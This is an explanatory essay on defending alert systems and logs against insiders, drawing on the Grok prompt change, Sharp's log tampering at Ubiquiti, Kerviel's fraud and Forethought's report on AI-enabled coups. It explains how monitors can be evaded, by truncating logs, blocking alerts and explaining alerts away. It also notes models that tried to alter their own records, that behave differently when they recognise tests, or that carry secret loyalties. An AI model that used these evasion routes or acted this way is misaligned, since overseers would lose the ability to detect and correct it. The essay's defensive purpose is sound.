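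Nobody is known to have suppressed an alert in the Grok case, but it is relevant because an alert rule, like a system prompt, is a short text that affects everything the system does afterwards. Grok's users could see the effect of the system prompt change in its replies. If the engineer adds an exception to an alert rule, the only effect is that the officer doesn't receive a page, and the officer has no reason to expect one.

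xAI promised three remedies, which The Decoder lists: publishing its system prompts, reviewing changes more strictly so that individual employees could not make them without authorisation, and setting up a monitoring team that works around the clock. Stricter review deals with the cause most directly. Publication lets outsiders look for suspicious instructions, but someone who can get around the review might also change the running prompt and leave the published copy as it was. xAI had given a similar explanation for an incident in February, when it blamed a former OpenAI employee, so its safeguards had apparently failed twice in about three months.

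The software company can enforce review at the point where a rule takes effect:

1. The engineer proposes a change, and someone in another team approves the exact text.
2. The review system computes a digest of the approved rules and signs it with a key that the engineer cannot use.
3. The gate loads only rules whose digest has a valid signature.
4. A separate machine regularly compares the digest of the running rules with the approved one and pages an officer if they differ.

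The third step matters most because it blocks a rule that skipped the review. The fourth helps if the engineer gets around the third.

Removing alerts needs more care than adding them, so the company could let one person add an alert immediately but require two approvals and a day's wait to remove one. If a faulty rule floods the officers with alerts at night, they can group its alerts for a few hours while the gate keeps recording each event. A rule can also stop working without any change to its text if somebody cuts off its data. Test events that should trigger each rule will reveal this, and the engineer should not know when they will occur.

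### Altering the record

Nickolas Sharp was a senior developer whose employer paid him nearly $250,000 a year, in part to help keep the company safe. The U.S. Attorney's Office for the Southern District of New York calls the employer "Company-1" in *Former Employee Of Technology Company Sentenced To Six Years In Prison*. Bloomberg Law's *Engineer Gets 6 Years After Saying His Theft Made Ubiquiti Safer* (2023) identifies it as Ubiquiti, which makes networking equipment.

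In December 2020 Sharp used his administrative access to download gigabytes of confidential data. He altered log retention policies, which control how long a system keeps its records, and renamed session files to make it look as if colleagues were responsible. In January he joined the team repairing the damage, and while on it he posed as an anonymous hacker and demanded 50 bitcoin, then worth about $1.9 million, to return the data and reveal a supposed weakness. The company refused, and he published some of the files.

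Sharp therefore interfered with the record, with his colleagues' judgement of who was responsible, and with the follow-up. He had hidden his location with a virtual private network, but a brief internet outage at his home exposed his real IP address during the theft, according to the U.S. Department of Justice. A company can't rely on such an accident to identify an insider. Sharp pleaded guilty in 2023 and received six years in prison. The judge rejected his claim that the theft had begun as an "unsanctioned security drill".

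A forward-secure log would make such tampering easier to detect. It begins with a secret key, K(1), and the company gives a copy to a verifier who does not administer the log. For each entry i, the logging software takes three steps:

1. It computes a tag from the entry and the current key K(i). Nobody can produce the right tag without that key.
2. It derives the next key, K(i + 1) = H(K(i)). H is a one-way hash function, so anyone who has K(i) can compute K(i + 1), but nobody can in practice work backwards.
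3. It erases K(i).

Suppose the engineer takes over the logging machine just after entry 100, when it holds only K(101). The engineer can compute every later key and forge future entries, but altering entry 60 would require a new tag made with K(60), which is no longer on the machine. The verifier can start from K(1), compute all the keys in order and find any entry whose tag does not match. Deleting entry 60 would also be detected, because the verifier would check the old entry 61 with K(60) and its tag, which the software made with K(61), would not match.

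The tags don't reveal that the newest entries have been deleted. If the engineer removes entries 96 to 100, the remaining 95 all have correct tags, and the file is identical to an unaltered log that ended at entry 95. The engineer can't add a convincing new entry 96 without K(96), but a log that stops there may look like the result of a crash. The verifier therefore needs to know how many entries there should be. Once a minute, the logging machine can send the latest entry number and tag to a second machine that accepts new values and never deletes old ones. If the second machine has received number 100, a log that ends at entry 95 is missing entries 96 to 100.

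The engineer can still delete whatever the software has written since the last report. For an exploit request, the gate should send a report straight away and wait for a receipt before it releases anything.

The scheme has other limits. An engineer who controlled the machine from the start could have copied K(1) before the software erased it, and a backup of the machine may contain old keys. The verifier could forge the whole log, so the verifier should be someone with no access to the gate. If the engineer deletes everything, the company will know that someone tampered with the log but not what the entries contained.

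A simpler defence against Sharp's changes to the retention policies is a full copy of the logs in storage whose minimum retention period no single administrator can shorten. If that copy also recorded the credentials and network address behind each session, a renamed session file would not match it. A tag proves only that an entry has not changed since the software wrote it. If the engineer uses a colleague's stolen credentials, the log will record the colleague's name and the tag will still be valid.

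### Detecting an alert that never arrives

If the engineer blocks the gate's messages, the officer sees no alerts, just as on a quiet day. A heartbeat, which is a signal the gate sends at regular intervals, lets the officer tell the two apart. Suppose the gate sends one every 60 seconds, and the receiver raises an alarm after three misses in a row. If the engineer cuts the connection just after a signal arrives, the third missed signal is due three minutes later. The receiver allows up to a minute for a late signal, so the alarm sounds within about four minutes.

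Networks also lose messages by accident. If 1% of signals disappear at random, the chance of losing three particular signals in a row is 0.01³, or one in a million. At one signal a minute, or 525,600 a year, random loss causes roughly one false alarm every two years.

| Misses before an alarm | Longest delay | False alarms from random loss |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | About 3 minutes | About 53 a year |
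| 3 | About 4 minutes | About one every 2 years |
| 4 | About 5 minutes | About one every 190 years |

The calculation that makes three misses look like a good compromise assumes that each loss is independent. Real losses often come together, for instance when a router restarts. If the network fails for five minutes once a month, the receiver will raise 12 false alarms a year whether the limit is two, three or four misses. Sending each heartbeat over two separate networks reduces these alarms much more than raising the limit does.

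The engineer could also replace the gate's signals with recordings of earlier ones. Each heartbeat should therefore include a new number and a tag made with a secret key, as a log entry does. It should also include the digest of the running alert rules and the number of the latest log entry, so that the receiver can detect a changed rule or a shortened log as well as a broken connection.

A more careful insider would let the heartbeats through and block only the alerts. To prevent this, the gate can put alerts inside the heartbeats. Every heartbeat has the same length and contains an encrypted field that holds either an alert or filler. Without the key, the insider can't tell which it holds, and can stop the alerts only by stopping the heartbeats. The gate should still send urgent alerts immediately by another route, because the next heartbeat may be up to a minute away.

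Four minutes is also too long when a request can produce an exploit in two. The gate should refuse exploit requests unless it has a recent signed reply from the receiver. An engineer who cuts the connection then loses access to the exploit as well. The same rule applies during planned maintenance, which would otherwise give an insider a good excuse for turning off the heartbeat.

### Explaining alerts away

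Technical defences can ensure that an alert arrives, but the recipient may then ask the insider about it. Jérôme Kerviel, a trader at the French bank Société Générale, made unauthorised bets on stock-market indices and hid them behind fictitious trades that appeared to cancel the risk. His position reached €49 billion in January 2008, and the affair cost the bank €4.9 billion.

Société Générale's *Mission Green* (2008), a report by the bank's own inspectors, lists 74 alerts, of which 39 were directly linked to the fraud, 25 were indirectly linked and 10 had no established link. The inspectors counted e-mail exchanges in which a control department had noticed something wrong, not unread automatic alarms, and Kerviel answered the questions that staff asked.

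He knew when each check took place and usually cancelled a fictitious trade before the bank would have to confirm or settle it. If someone asked about a trade, he gave an explanation, corrected the entry or cancelled it. That removed the discrepancy, and the procedures required nothing more of the control staff. He also varied the kinds of fictitious trade to deal with the same controllers less often, and he used forged e-mails seven times. The inspectors found that staff had mostly followed the procedures but had seldom checked whether his answers were true. They also found that staff did not tell their superiors about anomalies, even large ones, unless a procedure required it.

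The last alerts exposed Kerviel because the accounting department held data that he could no longer change. On 7 January 2008, a daily risk report showed an enormous exposure from eight trades. An employee asked him about it the next day and later admitted not understanding his reply. Kerviel cancelled the trades on 9 January, the exposure disappeared from the report, and the staff concerned considered the problem solved. But the accounting department had received a copy of the data on 8 January. When it used that copy to calculate how much capital the bank needed, the trades made the figure far higher than anyone expected.

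More people questioned him over the following days. He changed his account of who was on the other side of the trades and supplied a forged confirmation. The bank contacted the supposed trading partner on Saturday 19 January and learned that the deal did not exist.

Suppose that staff had independently checked one alert in 20 with an outside party, and that any such check on the 39 directly linked alerts would have exposed the fraud. Kerviel's chance of escaping detection across all 39 would have been 0.95³⁹, or about 14%. If staff had checked one alert in ten, it would have been less than 2%. Some of his trades named no outside party, so the real chance of catching him would have been lower, but the calculation suggests that checking even a small random share of explanations is worthwhile.

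Officers at the exploit gate should likewise confirm an explanation with someone the suspect did not suggest. If the engineer claims that a replayed approval came from a planned test, the officer should call the manager who schedules tests, using a number from the company's own records. Alerts about one person should go into a single file, whichever team notices them. If seven teams each see one odd event, they may all accept an excuse that someone who knew about all seven events would reject.

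### Who controls the rules and receives the alerts

Separation of duties means giving the steps of a sensitive process to different people, so that no one person can both commit an abuse and hide it. The roles for the exploit gate could be divided as follows.

| Role | Can | Cannot |
|---|---|---|
| Gate engineer | Propose and install approved changes | Approve changes to the rules or delete the outside copy of the log |
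| Log keeper | Store and verify records | Change the rules or use the gate |
| Security officer | Stop a session and investigate an alert | Alter records or close a serious case alone |
| Outside recipient | Receive alerts and heartbeats, and demand answers | Use the gate or see an exploit |

The engineer now needs help from at least one other person. The people in these roles, like the approvers of a request, should have separate accounts and managers, because a shared manager could pressure them all. A company with too few staff for this can pay another firm to store the log and receive the heartbeats, which also keeps the copy out of reach of the company's own administrators.

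Someone from a separate division may not be an independent check. Société Générale's inspectors found signs that an assistant assigned to Kerviel might have colluded with him. The assistant worked for a separate division and was supposed to be a first check on Kerviel's trading, yet he entered almost 15% of the fictitious trades. When another team asked him about a discrepancy in July 2007, he passed on Kerviel's explanation unchanged. The inspectors could not question him because of the criminal investigation, so they left the matter to the courts. Even if he was innocent, the arrangement was weak because colleagues could mistake Kerviel's answer for the view of an independent division.

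Compulsory time off would have made Kerviel's concealment harder. His managers noted his reluctance to take holidays four times but accepted his reasons. An insider who has to keep answering questions can't easily be away, so a company should require everyone who runs the gate or its alerts to take two consecutive weeks off each year while someone else handles their cases. To keep someone like Sharp out of the investigation, the company should choose investigators who had no access to the affected system at the time of the incident. Sharp's employer might have had trouble finding enough such experts, but it could have let the people with access answer questions and kept them out of the investigators' discussions.

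An outside recipient protects against a group of insiders, or against managers who would rather not know, but it must be able to insist on an independent answer. In November 2007 the derivatives exchange Eurex sent Société Générale two letters about Kerviel's trading, including purchases of 6,000 futures contracts, worth nearly €1.2 billion, in two hours. The department that handled the letters passed on Kerviel's own explanations. It later proposed a conference call, but Eurex did not respond. An outside recipient of the gate's alerts should have a named contact who does not work with the suspect, a deadline for the answer, and the right to inspect the original record.

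AI companies face the same problem with their model weights. In 2024 the RAND Corporation advised them to keep all copies on a few monitored systems, give fewer people access and run programmes against insider threats. Restricting access leaves fewer people who could steal the weights, but those who remain are often senior staff with the most control over the monitoring.

### When the culprit leads the organisation

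Kerviel insisted that his superiors knew what he was doing, which they denied. The bank's inspectors concluded that his superiors did not know about the concealed positions but had reacted poorly to several warnings. Mediapart describes a later report that was more doubtful, given the number of alerts in 2007. If a manager tolerates an abuse, sending that manager more alerts will not help.

The problem is greatest when the culprit leads the organisation and can command everyone who receives an alert. Forethought's *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025) examines how one person or a small group might use AI to seize control of a state. It uses scenarios and arguments instead of cases because it covers future systems that surpass the best human experts in fields such as weapons development and hacking. It argues that the biggest risks come from heads of state, military officials and the leaders of AI projects.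 A project leader might use a model without its safeguards, or train one with a "secret loyalty", a hidden aim of serving that leader.

Forethought therefore wants security that holds against even the most senior executives. A model without safeguards should be available only through an interface that logs and monitors its use, or only with several people's permission. Companies might also avoid making such models at all. Different human teams should control different stages of development, even after AI can do the work, and several people should review all the code. The company should compute a digest of a model's weights immediately after training, save it in several safe places and regularly check that the weights still match. This works like the digest of the alert rules, but it can't reveal a secret loyalty that was already in the weights when the company computed it.

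It also recommends ways for people outside the leader's control to find out. Companies would tell trusted outsiders who is using their systems, for what and with how much computing power. The systems would alert independent parties if someone asked for help with a coup. Employees who report abuses would have secure channels and protection from retaliation.

The defences described above vary in how well they work against a chief executive. The executive can replace the two people who approve rule changes, and officers in different reporting lines all ultimately report to the executive. A forward-secure log prevents the executive from rewriting old entries unnoticed, but the executive can order the verifier not to check it. The executive can also order staff to stop a heartbeat sent to an outside recipient, but the recipient will notice within minutes and can ask why. The protection then depends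 on the recipient's powers, since a regulator might suspend a licence but an auditor with no powers might only write a letter.

Forethought concedes that a powerful leader could remove many of these safeguards. But it argues that a leader can't unilaterally change some of them, such as terms in a contract between an AI company and a government, and that removing others would harm people powerful enough to resist. It also expects that many leaders would seize power only if an easy opportunity arose, so even removable safeguards could prevent some attempts. That is plausible but untested, and it gives little reassurance about a leader who plans years ahead and weakens one safeguard at a time.

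The outside recipient could also be part of the plot. Heads of state are among the possible plotters, so an alert sent only to a government ministry might reach one of them. Forethought suggests sharing sensitive information with many employees, executive officials, legislators from all the major parties, and expert bodies such as AI safety institutes and independent auditors.

Each extra recipient adds to the risk of a leak. If ten recipients each have an independent 1% chance of leaking in a year, the chance that at least one leaks is almost 10%. Forethought accepts that national security, intellectual property and the risk of misuse will sometimes rule out publication, and proposes redacted versions. A company could reduce the risk further by sending outsiders only the time and severity of each alert and a cryptographic digest of the full record. The company would keep the record itself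 until an outsider had grounds to demand it. If the company then supplied a different record, the outsider could detect the substitution because the digest would not match.

A more ordinary objection, which Forethought acknowledges, is that many of its security measures could reduce productivity or create legal risk. Researchers often fine-tune models (train them further for a particular purpose), and any fine-tuning might remove a model's safeguards. If a company starts 200 such runs a day and a second person spends five minutes approving each one, the approvals take about 17 hours of work. A large company can spare that time, but approver fatigue is a greater problem. Logging every run and reviewing the riskiest ones, along with a sample of the others, would probably work better than requiring 200 approvals.

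The risk of false accusations may be the hardest objection to answer. Forethought notes that some misuse looks like lawful activity. Lobbying is legal, and someone who wants to fix a security flaw has to find it first, as an attacker does. Suppose a company has 20 leaders, and each has a one in 1,000 chance of attempting serious misuse in a given year. The company can expect one attempt every 50 years. If the leaders hold a total of 1,000 sensitive sessions with the model each year and the monitor wrongly flags 1% of them, the company can expect ten false accusations a year, or about 500 for each real attempt.

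An automatic alert about a leader should start a confidential review but not count as a finding of guilt. Evidence from several sessions is usually more informative than one suspicious request, and Forethought recommends reviewing patterns of use together with each person's role. The leader should be able to respond to the evidence, but should not choose the reviewers or decide when the review ends.

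People can also make false reports deliberately. After the FBI searched his home, Sharp posed as a whistleblower and told journalists that an unknown hacker had broken into the company. He also tried to get regulators to investigate it. The company's shares fell by about 20% in a day or two after the stories appeared, a loss of more than $4 billion in market value. Outside recipients should be able to compare a person's account with records that came directly from the system. That would help them recognise a false report and would protect an honest employee whose managers claim that nothing happened.

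### AI systems as insiders

An AI agent with permission to use a company's systems can abuse that permission much as an employee can. In *We Need to Talk About the Insider Risk from AI*, a 2025 commentary for the British defence institute RUSI, Paul Martin and Sarah Mercer define an insider as a person who betrays trust by behaving in potentially harmful ways. They argue the definition also works for AI if "entity" replaces "person". An AI system might cause harm because an outside attacker has subverted it, because it pursues its own aim, or because it makes a mistake.

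Martin and Mercer divide the defences against human insiders into three groups: measures before an organisation grants access, such as vetting; measures afterwards, such as continuous monitoring; and foundations, such as governance. They think the same principles apply to AI, but they expect AI insiders to be harder to detect than human ones because an AI system can take in more information and find more patterns in it. They made this prediction when, by their account, few real cases had become public.

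OpenAI found that models sometimes tried to alter their own records, but no attempt it observed affected the logs its monitors saw. This supports keeping the authoritative log where an agent can't write to it. The actions of an agent at the exploit gate should create log entries, but the agent should have no permission to edit them, change the alert rules or contact the heartbeat receiver.

Separation of duties needs adapting for AI, because the same text can mislead every copy of a model. If one copy writes the alert rules, another reviews them and a third sorts the alerts, their three accounts may share a single point of failure. The company should use people or unrelated models for some of these roles, and check that an agent can't communicate with the system that monitors it.

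Before granting access, a company can test an AI system in a way that it can't test a person. It can put the model in an isolated copy of the gate, give it a reason to hide a mistake and an apparent opportunity to delete an alert, and repeat the trial hundreds of times. If the model never tries to delete the alert in 300 independent trials, the company can be 95% confident that the true rate of attempts is below 1%. That is a weak guarantee at 10,000 comparable tasks a day, because a rate just under 1% could still mean nearly 100 attempts a day. The model may also recognise the test and behave differently in real use, so the company has to keep monitoring it after granting access.

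The same doubts apply to Forethought's proposal that AI systems should report a leader's misconduct. The leader's company trains the system, and a model with a secret loyalty to the leader would not send the alert. An attacker might also trick an honest model into accusing someone. Forethought recommends that independent auditors check for hidden loyalties, with access to the model's internals, its training data and, ideally, its training code. Until such audits are reliable, an AI system's report, or the lack of one, should be only one piece of evidence alongside logs and human witnesses that the leader does not control.
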